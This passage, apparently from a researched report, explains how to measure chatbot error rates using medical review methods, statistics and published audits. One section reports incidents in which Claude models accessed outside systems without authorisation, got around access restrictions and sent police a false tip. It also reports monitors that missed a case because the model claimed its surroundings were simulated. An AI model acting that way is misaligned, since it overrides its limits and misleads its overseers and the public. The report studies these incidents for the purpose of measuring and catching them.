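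Every step in such a chain adds uncertainty. If the exposure estimate is double the true value, any rate calculated from it will be half the true rate. Mengesha and colleagues therefore rank direct measurement first, a combination of partial figures second, and a range from experts third. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, they recommend giving no estimate.

### How the unit changes the rate

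A rate also depends on whether reviewers count errors per sentence, per document or per person. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), doctors checked 450 notes on medical consultations from tests of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The doctors found invented statements in 191 of 12,999 sentences, or 1.47%.

That sounds low, but a doctor reads whole notes. If errors are independent, meaning that one invented sentence makes another no more or less likely, the chance that a 20-sentence note contains at least one is:

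1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁰ ≈ 0.26

So about 26% of such notes would contain an invented statement. The notes in the study averaged 29 sentences, which would raise the figure to 35%.

Errors often come in clusters, however. A model that mishears the name of a drug may repeat it throughout a note. Clustering leaves the number of invented sentences unchanged but concentrates them in fewer notes:

share of notes affected = average errors per note ÷ average errors per affected note

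A 20-sentence note contains an average of 0.294 invented sentences. If each affected note contains three, only about 10% of notes are affected. If every sentence in an affected note is invented, the share falls to 1.47%. The share reaches its maximum of 29% if no note contains more than one invented sentence. The 26% is therefore close to the maximum, and the true figure is probably lower. Finding it requires counting affected notes directly.

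The unit can also distort comparisons between kinds of error. Asgari and colleagues found 3.8 omissions and 0.4 inventions per note, a ninefold difference. Measured by sentence, omissions look only a little over twice as common. Relevant information that the notes left out appeared in 3.45% of the sentences in the consultation transcripts, while 1.47% of the sentences in the notes contained inventions. These percentages understate the difference because the transcripts were almost four times as long as the notes.

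### Drawing the sample

In a simple random sample, every use has the same chance of selection, so the share of errors in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the base rate. The estimate's precision depends almost entirely on the size of the sample, not the population, so a sample of 1,500 conversations estimates the base rate for ten billion uses about as precisely as for ten million.

A convenience sample lacks this property, however large it is. In the study by Ackfeld and colleagues, emergency doctors enrolled patients themselves and filled in a questionnaire on each one. They enrolled 515 of the 3,971 patients admitted to the ward, and five of the 44 doctors supplied 51% of the cases. If doctors tended to skip the questionnaire when a case was difficult, the discrepancy rate of 10.1% would be too low. Samples of conversations that chatbot users rate or choose to share have the same weakness.

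Simple random samples can contain very few of the cases that matter most. Suppose 2% of a million conversations are about medicines. A random sample of 1,000 would include only about 20 of them. In a *stratified* sample, reviewers divide the population into groups, called strata, and draw a separate random sample from each. They might read 500 conversations about medicines and 500 others, with these invented results:

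| | Share of all conversations | Errors found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 2% | 40 of 500 | 8% |
| Everything else | 98% | 5 of 500 | 1% |

To get the overall rate, reviewers weight each group's rate by its share of all conversations: 0.02 × 8% + 0.98 × 1% = 1.14%. Without weights, the result would be 45 errors in 1,000, or 4.5%, almost four times the correct rate. Weighting also works when reviewers use triggers (signs that an error is more likely) to choose extra records, as long as they know each record's chance of selection.

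The stratified sample estimates the overall rate less precisely than a simple random sample of 1,000, with a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points rather than 0.7. But it gives the reviewers a usable estimate for medicines.

### How far off the estimate could be

A sample rarely matches the population exactly, so an estimate needs a confidence interval. A method for 95% intervals should give a range that contains the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. The textbook formula is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of errors in a sample of n cases. It works badly when errors are rare. For 3 errors in 300 cases, it gives a range from −0.1% to 2.1%, which includes impossible negative rates.

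The Wilson interval avoids this problem. With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 3 errors in 300, this gives a range of 0.3% to 2.9%. Marx and colleagues used the same method for their study, where 52 of 347 patients had errors, and got 11.6% to 19.1%.

If reviewers find no errors in n independent cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true error rate is approximately 3/n. This shortcut, called the rule of three, comes from finding the rate p at which the chance of seeing no errors, (1 − p)ⁿ, equals 5%. Zero errors in 300 cases therefore put the upper limit near 1%. Drug researchers use the rule to plan studies. According to *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, finding no liver problems in 1,250 patients would have given 95% confidence that the true rate was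 below 2.4 per 1,000.

The guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the search was before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If reviewers notice only half of the errors, the upper limit on the error rate after finding none in 300 cases is 2% rather than 1%. These intervals don't account for reviewers' mistakes, which need separate corrections.

Clustering makes intervals wider as well. If reviewers take m cases from each practice, or from each chatbot user, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor called the design effect:

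design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here ρ measures how much more alike cases from the same cluster are than cases from different clusters, from 0 (no more alike) to 1 (identical). In planning the English study, Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues assumed ρ = 0.05 and 80 usable records from each of 50 practices. The design effect would then be about 5, so the 4,000 usable records would provide only as much information as 800 independent ones. The practices turned out to differ much less than that. The published interval for the 4.3% estimate, from 3.6% to 5.2%, is about as narrow as it would have been without clustering.

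### When the model changes during sampling

A sample drawn over several months may cover several versions of an AI system with different error rates. In the self-harm study, Mengesha and colleagues put ChatGPT's share of undesirable answers at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October to December. Their full-year figure of 33% matches none of these periods and is about four times the October to December rate.

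The error rate can also change while the model stays the same. In two of the tests by Asgari and colleagues, GPT-4 summarised the same 25 consultations with different instructions. The notes contained 9 invented statements in one test and 54 in the other, where GPT-4 first extracted facts from the transcript. A company could change its instructions in this way without announcing a new version.

The best remedy is to treat each version as a stratum and publish a separate error rate for each. This requires knowing which version produced each answer, but Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) could not get version numbers for any of the three commercial note-writing products they audited in *One note in three*. Reviewers without version numbers can at least record the date of each answer and spread the sample evenly over the period, so that they have a chance of detecting a sudden change.

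Small samples will reveal only large changes. Reviewers would need about 2,300 cases from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that an update cut the error rate from 2% to 1%.

### Which errors random review can't measure

The sample size needed for a given precision is roughly:

n = z²(1 − p) ÷ (p × r²)

Here r is the acceptable margin of error divided by the error rate. For an error rate of 1%, r = 0.5 means a margin of half a percentage point. The table compares an error that happens once in 100 uses with one that happens once in 100,000, assuming independent cases and perfect reviewers.

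| Goal | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of finding at least one | 300 | 300,000 |
| Estimate within half of the true rate | 1,500 | 1.5 million |
| Estimate within a fifth of the true rate | 9,500 | 9.6 million |

At five minutes per case, one reviewer would need about three weeks to read 1,500 cases and around 70 years to read 1.5 million. Reviewers' mistakes are also a much bigger problem when errors are rare. A reviewer who wrongly flags one in 1,000 sound answers would produce about 100 false alarms for every real error of the rarer kind.

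Random review by people is therefore practical for errors that occur in at least one of every few hundred uses. For errors that occur around once in several thousand uses, it can usually show only that the rate is below some limit. If an error happens once in 100,000 uses, a sample of 3,000 with no errors would still leave an upper limit of one in 1,000, which is 100 times the true rate. An error this rare can still matter, because a chatbot with ten million uses a month would make it about 100 times. If the error was hard to notice, neither a random sample nor an incident database would be likely to reveal it.

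## Reviewing a sample of real records

Experts' time is expensive, so medical researchers usually review a sample of records in two stages. Trained reviewers first check every record for triggers, and then only the records with at least one get a full review. One common trigger is a dose of naloxone, a drug that reverses the effects of opioids. A patient who needs naloxone on an ordinary ward may have received too much morphine, though a dose of naloxone doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake.

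### From the Harvard study to the Global Trigger Tool

Brennan, Leape and colleagues made two-stage review well known with the Harvard Medical Practice Study (1991). Nurses and records analysts screened about 30,000 randomly selected records of 1984 hospital stays in New York State. They looked for general signs of trouble, such as a death, a readmission or an unexpected return to the operating room. Doctors then reviewed the flagged records and decided whether medical care had injured the patient. Sharek (2012), in *The Emergence of the Trigger Tool as the Premier Measurement Strategy*, gives the study's result as 3.7 adverse events per 100 admissions.

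The Global Trigger Tool, which found most of the adverse events in the study by Classen and colleagues, follows the same plan with a longer and more precise list of signs. According to PSNet's *Triggers and Trigger Tools* (2019), a guide on AHRQ's patient safety website, it has 53 triggers. Some are as broad as a call to the hospital's emergency team, and others are as specific as a very low blood sugar reading. A review goes roughly like this:

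1. The hospital draws a random sample of records from patients who have gone home or died.
2. Two clinicians separately check each record for triggers.
3. If they find one, they review the whole record to decide whether care injured the patient.
4. A doctor checks their conclusions and settles any disagreements.
5. The reviewers grade each injury by severity, from temporary harm that needed treatment up to death.

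Reviewers are supposed to ignore at first whether the injury was preventable. In studies that Sharek cites, researchers judged between 44% and 63% of the adverse events to be preventable.

The tool is meant for routine use. Sharek gives a recommended workload of 20 records a month at 20 minutes each, which is less than seven hours. But a sample that small can't show whether a hospital improved from one month to the next. If a third of patients suffer an adverse event, the margin of error on 20 records is about 21 percentage points either way. Even a year of 240 records leaves a margin of 6 points.

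American studies with the tool found between 25 and 49 adverse events per 100 admissions, 7 to 13 times the Harvard figure. Part of the gap comes from the tool's broader definition of harm, since Brennan and colleagues counted only injuries that lengthened the hospital stay or left the patient disabled at discharge. The tool's results also depend on who uses it. Sharek, who helped develop trigger tools for children's hospitals, describes agreement between reviewers as excellent, but PSNet cites a Swedish study in which experienced teams agreed only slightly more often than by chance.

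### Electronic triggers

A computer can search for well-defined triggers, so a hospital can screen all its records rather than a sample. Kawamura and colleagues studied patients who were unexpectedly admitted within 14 days of an outpatient visit, a group that a computer could identify from dates and admission codes alone. Some trigger tools also run while the patient is still in hospital, when staff may be able to limit the harm.

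Automatic screening works only for things that staff record in a searchable form. A computer can easily find a naloxone dose or a blood test result, but it may miss a nurse's note that a patient seemed confused, and it can't detect confusion that nobody recorded.

Triggers also bring back some of the bias that makes incident reports misleading. PSNet points out that the naloxone trigger misses many milder overdoses, because those patients never needed the drug. A hospital would seem to have more overdoses if it began giving naloxone sooner, and fewer if it became slower to recognise them.

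### Diagnostic errors among the sickest patients

Two of the general signs from the Harvard era still work well for finding diagnostic errors. *Diagnostic Errors in Hospitalized Adults Who Died or Were Transferred to Intensive Care* (Auerbach, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reviewed a random sample of 2,428 patients with general medical conditions at 29 American teaching hospitals in 2019. All had died, been moved to intensive care, or both. Two trained clinicians read each record.

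They found a missed or delayed diagnosis in 23% of the patients, and judged that the error harmed about 18% of all the patients. They also judged that a diagnostic error contributed to 6.6% of the 1,863 deaths.

The 23% should not be applied to hospital patients in general. Wrong diagnoses are one reason patients get worse, so they will be more common than usual in a sample of patients who got worse. Suppose that 5% of a hospital's patients die or go to intensive care, and that 23% of those had a diagnostic error. If 2% of the other patients also had one, the overall rate is about 3%. If 10% of them did, it is nearly 11%. Auerbach and colleagues reviewed none of the other patients, so their figure is consistent with either rate. Their reviewers also knew that every patient had deteriorated, which may have made early warning signs look clearer than they were at the time.

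### Triggers for AI conversations

An AI company could use the same method on its logs. Software would search all conversations for triggers, trained reviewers would check a random sample of the flagged ones against the case definition, and a specialist would confirm the errors and grade their severity. The specialist might be a pharmacist for advice about medicines, or an experienced programmer for code.

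The table lists triggers that a company could plausibly use. Each can also have an innocent explanation, so someone still has to read the conversation.

| Trigger | Possible error | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks the same question again | The answer missed the point | The user wanted a shorter version |
| The user reverts an edit that the AI made | The edit broke something | The user preferred the old wording |
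| A person overrides the AI's decision | The decision was wrong | The person knew something that the AI had no access to |
| The user abandons the task | The AI wasn't getting anywhere | The user had already got what they needed |

The main weakness of these triggers is that most depend on the user noticing a problem. The cook who gets a recipe with nuts may thank the chatbot and leave, and none of the four triggers would flag the conversation. Triggers for subtle errors have to work without the user's help. A computer could look for answers that cite a nonexistent source, give a dose above the limit on the official leaflet, or contradict something the chatbot said earlier. It could also flag every recipe request that mentions an allergy.

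Reviewers also need to sample conversations without triggers, because those can contain most of the errors even when the triggers work well. Suppose that triggers flag 3% of a million conversations, that 40% of the flagged ones contain an error, and that 2% of the others do. A flagged conversation is 20 times as likely to contain an error, but only 12,000 flagged conversations contain one, compared with 19,400 of the others. A company that reviewed only flagged conversations would miss more than 60% of the conversations with errors and couldn't know that it had.

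Reading unflagged conversations also helps reviewers find new triggers and avoid being misled by false trends. If users came to trust a chatbot more and stopped questioning its answers, the number of flagged errors would fall even if the chatbot were wrong as often as before.

### A review of 100,000 chatbot conversations

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) tried to measure how many failures users react to. They used WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their conversations without their names. Potts and Sudhof kept the English conversations and removed those that the chatbot refused immediately or that WildChat's labels marked as adversarial, explicit or impossible to classify. They drew a random sample of 100,000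 from the rest.

Three AI models read each conversation and tagged it with signals from a list of 63, such as "the user corrects the AI" or "the AI contradicts itself". Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then read a short summary of the tags, but not the conversation, and decided whether there had been a failure. It labelled a failure visible if the user reacted to it, for example by complaining or asking again, and invisible if the user didn't. Mixed conversations contained both kinds.

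| Label | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 7,632 | 12% |
| Invisible | 49,368 | 79% |
| Mixed | 5,557 | 9% |
| All failures | 62,557 | 100% |

Potts and Sudhof conclude that a company relying on complaints and other overt signs would catch only 12% of failures. Their figures suggest a somewhat higher number, because users also reacted to something in the mixed conversations. A perfect search for user reactions would flag both groups, or 21% of the conversations with a failure. Reviewers would still have to find the errors that users missed in the mixed conversations.

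The most common invisible failure was what Potts and Sudhof call the walkaway, in which the user leaves without reaching their goal and doesn't say why. Two others were also more common than visible failures. In a silent mismatch, the chatbot gives a plausible answer to a different question from the one the user meant. In a confidence trap, it states something false with complete certainty and the user accepts it.

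Visible failures were most overrepresented in software development. Potts and Sudhof suggest that programmers are good at spotting mistakes and inclined to point them out. Potts and Sudhof worry more about subjects in which users rarely complain, since a low rate of complaints could mean either that the chatbot did well or that users couldn't spot its mistakes.

### How many of the failures were really invisible

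The 79% figure depends heavily on short conversations. In 63% of the sample, the user sent only one message and so had no opportunity to react to the answer. Among longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible.

"Invisible" in this study also means something different from "subtle". If a student got a gibberish summary, saw at once that it was useless and closed the window, the study would count this highly salient failure as invisible. The conversation would look the same if the student had believed a false statement and left satisfied. Failures that users noticed before leaving therefore inflate the invisible share, and the study can't show by how much.

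The definition of failure is also broad. It includes off-target or inadequate answers as well as false ones, so ChatGPT didn't necessarily give false information in all of the 63% of conversations that had a failure.

The accuracy of the labels is also hard to judge. Potts and Sudhof read many conversations themselves while developing the categories, but they report no comparison of the final labels with human judgements. They had Opus 4.6 work from summaries because two AI models agreed more often when reading summaries than when reading the conversations. But two models reading the same summary could easily make the same mistake, particularly if the tags in it were wrong.

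Their figures also give two different failure rates for single-message conversations. Visible and mixed failures require a second message from the user, so all 13,189 of them should be in longer conversations. If they are half of the failures there, about 26,400 longer conversations had a failure. That leaves about 36,200 failures among the 63,000 single-message conversations, a rate of 57%. But when Potts and Sudhof drew 2,000 single-message conversations for a separate test, only 41.7% had a failure. The margin of error for a sample of 2,000 is about two percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference. Perhaps the labelling was stricter in one run than in the other, or the two samples differed in a way the paper doesn't describe.

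That separate test was meant to check whether the results still hold for newer models. Potts and Sudhof sent the users' original messages from the 2,000 conversations to GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, and labelled the new answers in the same way. Each newer model failed in fewer than 10% of cases, compared with 41.7% for the original answers. The vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible, but this was bound to happen because every conversation in the test had only one message from the user.

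The improvement is large enough that it is probably real, but the exact rates for newer models are less certain than the rate for the old ones. Potts and Sudhof say the labelling may have worked well partly because the AI reviewers were much more capable than the chatbots they reviewed. The reviewers lost that advantage with models of their own generation, and three of the four models in the test also helped to tag the answers. A model that fails to detect a false statement when writing it may also miss it when reviewing it.

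Potts and Sudhof also couldn't test longer conversations, because they had no real users to reply to the new answers. The questions were from 2023 and 2024, when people may have asked chatbots for simpler things than they do now.

The study gives good reason to think that users' reactions are a poor guide to how often a chatbot fails. Even in longer conversations, where users had the chance to object, they didn't react to any failure in half of the conversations that contained one. The study is a much weaker basis for estimating how often chatbots fail today or how many failures users don't notice.

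### How AI companies have reviewed their own logs

AI companies can search their own records, so they don't need a public collection like WildChat. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) presents the results of one such search. It describes cases in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites and servers, such as submitting a sensitive form or getting around a restriction on access to data. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

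Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, describes the search. Anthropic began in July 2026 with transcripts of cybersecurity tests, which were supposed to run without internet access, and later added other tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. It first looked only for incidents as severe as some it had already disclosed. When it found none, it broadened the search to milder ones. It was still searching a larger set of transcripts when it published.

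Anthropic grouped the cases into four categories but, as Rijo notes, didn't say how many cases it found, how many transcripts it reviewed, or in what share of runs the behaviour occurred. Outsiders therefore couldn't use the report to estimate how often these failures happen, compare Claude models, or tell whether next year's models are better.

Anthropic had given much more detail about an earlier search for incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described the tests as simulations without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to it. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and reported three incidents on 30 July. In August, while preparing transcripts for METR, an independent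 evaluation organisation, it found that the search had missed some tests with internet access, and that these contained a fourth incident.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, in two stages much like those of a hospital review. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed all of those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

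Four incidents in 481 million transcripts understates the rate, because most of those transcripts came from work in which the model had no internet connection or no reason to attack anything. The original 141,000 runs are a better starting point. The three incidents found there involved six runs, because one of them happened in four separate runs, so the rate is about one run in 23,500. The true rate could be higher, since some of the 141,000 runs may have had no working connection.

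Either stage could also have missed incidents. The first scan may have failed to recognise a sign of internet access, in which case Claude never saw the transcript, or Claude may have misread a flagged transcript. People could look for both problems by reviewing random samples of the flagged and unflagged transcripts.

AI reviewers can wrongly accept what a model writes about its situation. Anthropic tested whether some of its new monitoring systems, which read a model's written reasoning, would have caught the incidents. They would have missed the one Anthropic found most worrying, because the model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitors accepted this. Anthropic's staff had also given such statements too much weight. In July they described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but after more thorough analysis, which included rerunning the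 models from points in the transcripts, they decided the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Hospital reviewers face a similar problem when a doctor's notes explain a wrong diagnosis persuasively.

Anthropic found all of these cases late.

| Case | When it happened | When Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth unauthorised access incident | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Earliest of the first three | April 2026 | July 2026 |
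| False tip to a police website | 18 July 2026 | More than two months later |

*Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the date of the tip. Anthropic told the police about it 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. A letter from members of Congress, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, reports the detection of the April incident. The members write that Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after its competitor OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. OpenAI's well-known failure seems to have prompted Anthropic to look for failures that nobody had noticed.

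Without the review, some of those failures might never have been found. Most incident databases rely on someone outside the company noticing a failure, and a false tip on a police website can look much the same whether a person or an AI wrote it.

### What records leave out

A review can find only errors that leave evidence in the record. Sharek lists poor or incomplete documentation as a limit of every form of retrospective record review, including trigger tools. Chatbot logs contain the exact words of both sides, but they rarely show what happened next. Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues could read patients' notes for nine months after a consultation, whereas a chatbot log usually ends when the user gets an answer. Reviewers can see that a recipe contains nuts but not whether anyone with an allergy ate it, so they often have to grade the harm an error could have done rather than the harm it did.

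Logs can also lack facts that reviewers need to judge an answer, such as an illness the user mentioned only in an earlier conversation. If a programmer copies a chatbot's code into another program and the code fails there, the chatbot's log won't contain the failure.

Sometimes a company fails to keep the records that would make a review easy. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that was meant for internal use but also applied to about 50,000 contractors. It turned off the filters that block dangerous requests and stopped the system from recording which requests the filters would have flagged. The contractors generated about 133 million exchanges under this setting. A search of the usual list of flagged requests would have found nothing from them, which could easily have looked like good behaviour. Anthropic had to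 have a model read the raw conversations.

### Privacy and access

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their relationships and their employers' business. A random sample will include conversations that users never expected a stranger to read, and excluding the most private ones would make the sample less representative. Conversations about health, for instance, are more sensitive than most and more likely to contain an error that could hurt someone.

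Companies can reduce the intrusion in several ways, each of which makes the review less accurate. Removing names and places protects users, but it can remove details that matter, such as the country whose law a question is about. Asking for permission gives users a choice, but those who agree may use chatbots differently from those who refuse. WildChat's users knew that researchers would publish what they wrote, and probably avoided some subjects. A company can also have an AI model read the conversations and show reviewers only a summary, much as Opus 4.6 was given only tags in Potts and Sudhof's study. The reviewers can't spot an error that the model missed.

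Outside researchers have few ways to get recent conversations. WildChat ends in May 2024, and Potts and Sudhof know of only one comparable newer collection, ShareChat, which runs to October 2025. Both are too old to include the models people use now.

A company can give an outside organisation access under contract. Anthropic's agreement with METR lets METR read transcripts of the incidents and transcripts from outside that period, and allows employees to share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. But Anthropic chose METR and agreed the terms, and it can turn down others who ask. The members of Congress complain in their letter that the company was unwilling to give them information they requested about the incidents.

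Outside review matters because insiders and outsiders can reach different results from the same kind of records. PSNet cites a hospital study in which the Global Trigger Tool gave markedly different rates depending on whether the reviewers worked for the hospital. A company that won't open its logs can at least publish how many records it searched, the rule it used to flag them, how many errors it confirmed, and how many errors it found in a random sample of the records it didn't flag. An outsider could then check the company's arithmetic, but not whether its reviewers had judged the conversations correctly.

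## Sending in test questions when the records are closed

Outsiders who can't read a company's logs can still audit its chatbot by asking it questions and checking the answers. They know exactly how many questions they asked, so they can calculate an error rate, and they can look up the correct answers beforehand. But the error rate they find depends partly on which questions they choose.

### Standardized patients

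Medical researchers use a similar method with *standardized patients*, actors who present the same symptoms of a known condition to one clinician after another. Sometimes the actor arrives unannounced, so the clinician doesn't know to take more care than usual. The researchers know the correct diagnosis from the start, while someone reviewing old records has to work out what each patient had. Every clinician also sees the same case, so differences in their performance can't be due to some having patients who were harder to diagnose.

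Some conditions are difficult for actors to portray, so researchers may use simulated cases instead. *Diagnostic Errors in Obstetric Morbidity and Mortality* (Krenitsky, Perez-Urbano and Goffman, 2024) describes a study in the Philippines that gave 103 maternity care providers the same simulated cases. The providers misdiagnosed 29.8% of the cases overall. The error rate was 25% for a baby too large for the mother's pelvis, 31% for pre-eclampsia (a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy) and 33% for heavy bleeding after birth.

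The researchers chose three dangerous conditions, and most births involve none of them, so 29.8% isn't the share of mothers in the Philippines who get a wrong diagnosis. Krenitsky and colleagues point out that simulations don't usually reveal error rates among real patients.

The Philippine researchers also checked the charts of real patients at the same facilities, and found that misdiagnosis in the simulation was associated with about three times the odds of complications. The published confidence interval, 1.41 to 3.32, is oddly lopsided around the estimate of 2.97, so one of these numbers may be a misprint. Even so, the result suggests that performance on test cases is related to real care.

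### How to audit a chatbot

A careful audit of a chatbot has six steps:

1. Collect questions that people really ask, from search data or from staff who deal with the public, and keep the original wording.
2. Write the case definition and the correct answers before seeing any of the chatbot's answers.
3. Ask each question in a new chat, using the same product and default settings as the public.
4. Repeat each question several times, on different days.
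5. Save every answer with its date and, if possible, the version of the model.
6. Hide the chatbot's name from the people who grade the answers.

Asking each question several times matters because a chatbot can answer it correctly one day and wrongly the next. If it gets a question wrong 30% of the time, asking once will miss the problem 70% of the time, while asking five times will miss it only 17% of the time (0.7⁵).

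Asking many questions once each still gives a fair estimate of the average error rate. But it can't distinguish a chatbot that always fails on a tenth of the questions from one that fails on every question a tenth of the time. A user could catch many of the second chatbot's mistakes by asking again, but none of the first one's.

### News questions in 18 countries

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest audits. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The questions, which included "Who is the Pope?" and "Why did the US bomb Yemen?", came from real searches and were not chosen for difficulty. A total of 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

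The journalists checked the answers for problems with accuracy, sources and context, for opinion presented as fact, and for editorial comment that the sources didn't contain. They called an inaccuracy significant if it could materially mislead a reader. They found some problem in 81% of the answers and at least one significant problem in 45%.

Those figures include many answers that were factually correct. Sources were the most common significant problem, at 31%, often because the linked page didn't support the claim or because there was no link at all. Significant problems with accuracy, including misquotations, affected 20% of answers. The published counts for factual accuracy alone break down as follows:

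| Factual accuracy | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No inaccuracies | 1,364 | 50% |
| Minor inaccuracies only | 840 | 31% |
| Significant inaccuracies | 464 | 17% |
| Journalist didn't know | 41 | 2% |

About a third of the answers with any inaccuracy therefore had one serious enough to mislead. The 17% or 20% is a better estimate than the 45% of how often the assistants got the news badly wrong.

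The test also differed from ordinary use. Each question began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible". Few users would write this, and it may have affected how the assistants cited sources. Some broadcasters that normally block AI companies from reading their websites lifted the blocks for the test. The broadcasters also have a stake in the results because they worry about losing readers to AI assistants.

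The number of answers makes the study look more precise than it is, because assistants tend to struggle with the same questions. Excluding problems with sources, the share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 9% for a question about the 2026 World Cup to 48% for one about a trade war. If ρ in the design-effect formula is 0.05, the 2,709 answers provide about as much information as 500 independent ones. Adding questions would have improved precision more than collecting additional answers to the same 30.

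The results also became dated quickly. The free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o during the test, but OpenAI had replaced that model with a version of GPT-5 by the time the EBU published the report on 21 October 2025.

### Election questions in ten American states

In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and online manipulation, collected 2,400 answers from six AI models for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). For each of ten states, they wrote 15 ordinary questions about voting, with advice from current and former election officials, and five leading questions based on false or disputed claims. They asked each model every question once in English and once in Spanish.

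Before grading, they used official sources to write full answers to the ordinary questions. A language model then flagged possible errors and omissions, and seven analysts made the final judgements. The methodology doesn't mention hiding the models' names from the analysts.

| Answers to ordinary questions | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | 71% | 55% |
| Correct but incomplete or unclear | 16% | About 27% |
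| Outdated or inaccurate | 12% | 18% |

The main finding, that 29% of answers were flawed, comes from the 900 English answers to ordinary questions. The results for leading questions were much better, with a language model grader marking only 4 of 300 English answers as endorsing the false claim.

The share of serious errors is less clear. De la Fuente and colleagues write that 12% of the English answers could meaningfully mislead voters, but that figure counts only outdated and inaccurate answers. Their grading rules define an incomplete answer as one that could lead a voter to miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected. By that definition, all 29% could cause serious problems for voters.

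The wording of a question also made a large difference. Utah asks voters to write four digits from an identity document on a postal ballot, but officials can still count a ballot without them if the signature matches. Of the 12 answers to questions about this rule, 10 explained the exception. When the question was about postal voting more generally, only 9 of 36 answers mentioned the digits, and 4 of those 9 explained the exception. An audit that asks directly about each rule could therefore make a chatbot look more reliable than it is for voters who don't know which rule to ask about.

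De la Fuente and colleagues reached five of the six models through developer channels rather than the public apps, which may have different instructions and safeguards. They also chose states with recent legal changes or disputes over elections. They warn that the results don't estimate typical performance across the country.

### Full Fact's daily questions

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, began a trial in February 2026 in which it asked chatbots about false claims just before publishing articles that debunked them. It found 39 major errors in five months, including cases where chatbots said that AI-generated images were real. But it didn't report the total number of answers, so readers can't calculate an error rate.

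Google objected that Full Fact had tested outdated models through a developer channel, and said the public version of Gemini consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. But Full Fact had published its articles by then, and several chatbots in the trial had corrected themselves after those articles came out, sometimes citing them. Google's retest therefore doesn't show what Gemini would have told someone who asked while a false claim was still spreading.

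Full Fact then built a more systematic benchmark, and *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is its first report. Full Fact staff put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. People graded the answers against prepared ones for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions.

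The report calls the results "mixed" but gives no overall error rate or share of serious errors. Many answers were reliable, but some presented old information as current or described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. The second kind of error is particularly hard to notice because the answer is correct for some readers.

Asking the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks would produce 1,540 answers from each chatbot. This is a good way to find out whether a chatbot changes its answers, but it covers only 22 questions. Full Fact publishes the questions and its model answers, which lets others check the grading but also lets a company correct those 22 answers without improving the chatbot in general. Auditors can guard against this by keeping some questions secret.

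### Why the error rate depends on the auditor

Other 2026 audits of chatbots' election answers found very different rates. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports Forum AI's results. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) gives those of the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, summarizing reporting by the American public broadcaster NPR.

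| Auditor | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Forum AI | A problem with accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |
| Forum AI | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| ISD, in English | Incomplete, outdated or inaccurate | 29% |
| Innovating for the Public Good | Outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |
| ISD, in English | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% |
| Innovating for the Public Good | An error that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |

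Some of the gap comes from different case definitions, and the two rates for outdated or inaccurate answers are close. But the auditors also tested different chatbots with different questions.

Results can vary by a similar amount within a single study. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC news. Chatbots that answered 88% to 96% of well-formed questions correctly got only 19% to 70% right when the questions contained a subtle false premise. Across all six, accuracy also fell by an average of 16 to 17 percentage points when the chatbots had to write an answer instead of choosing from five options.

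The auditors decided how many questions of each kind to ask, so none of these rates is a base rate. To get a base rate, auditors can weight the results for each kind of question by its share of real use, as they would with a stratified sample.

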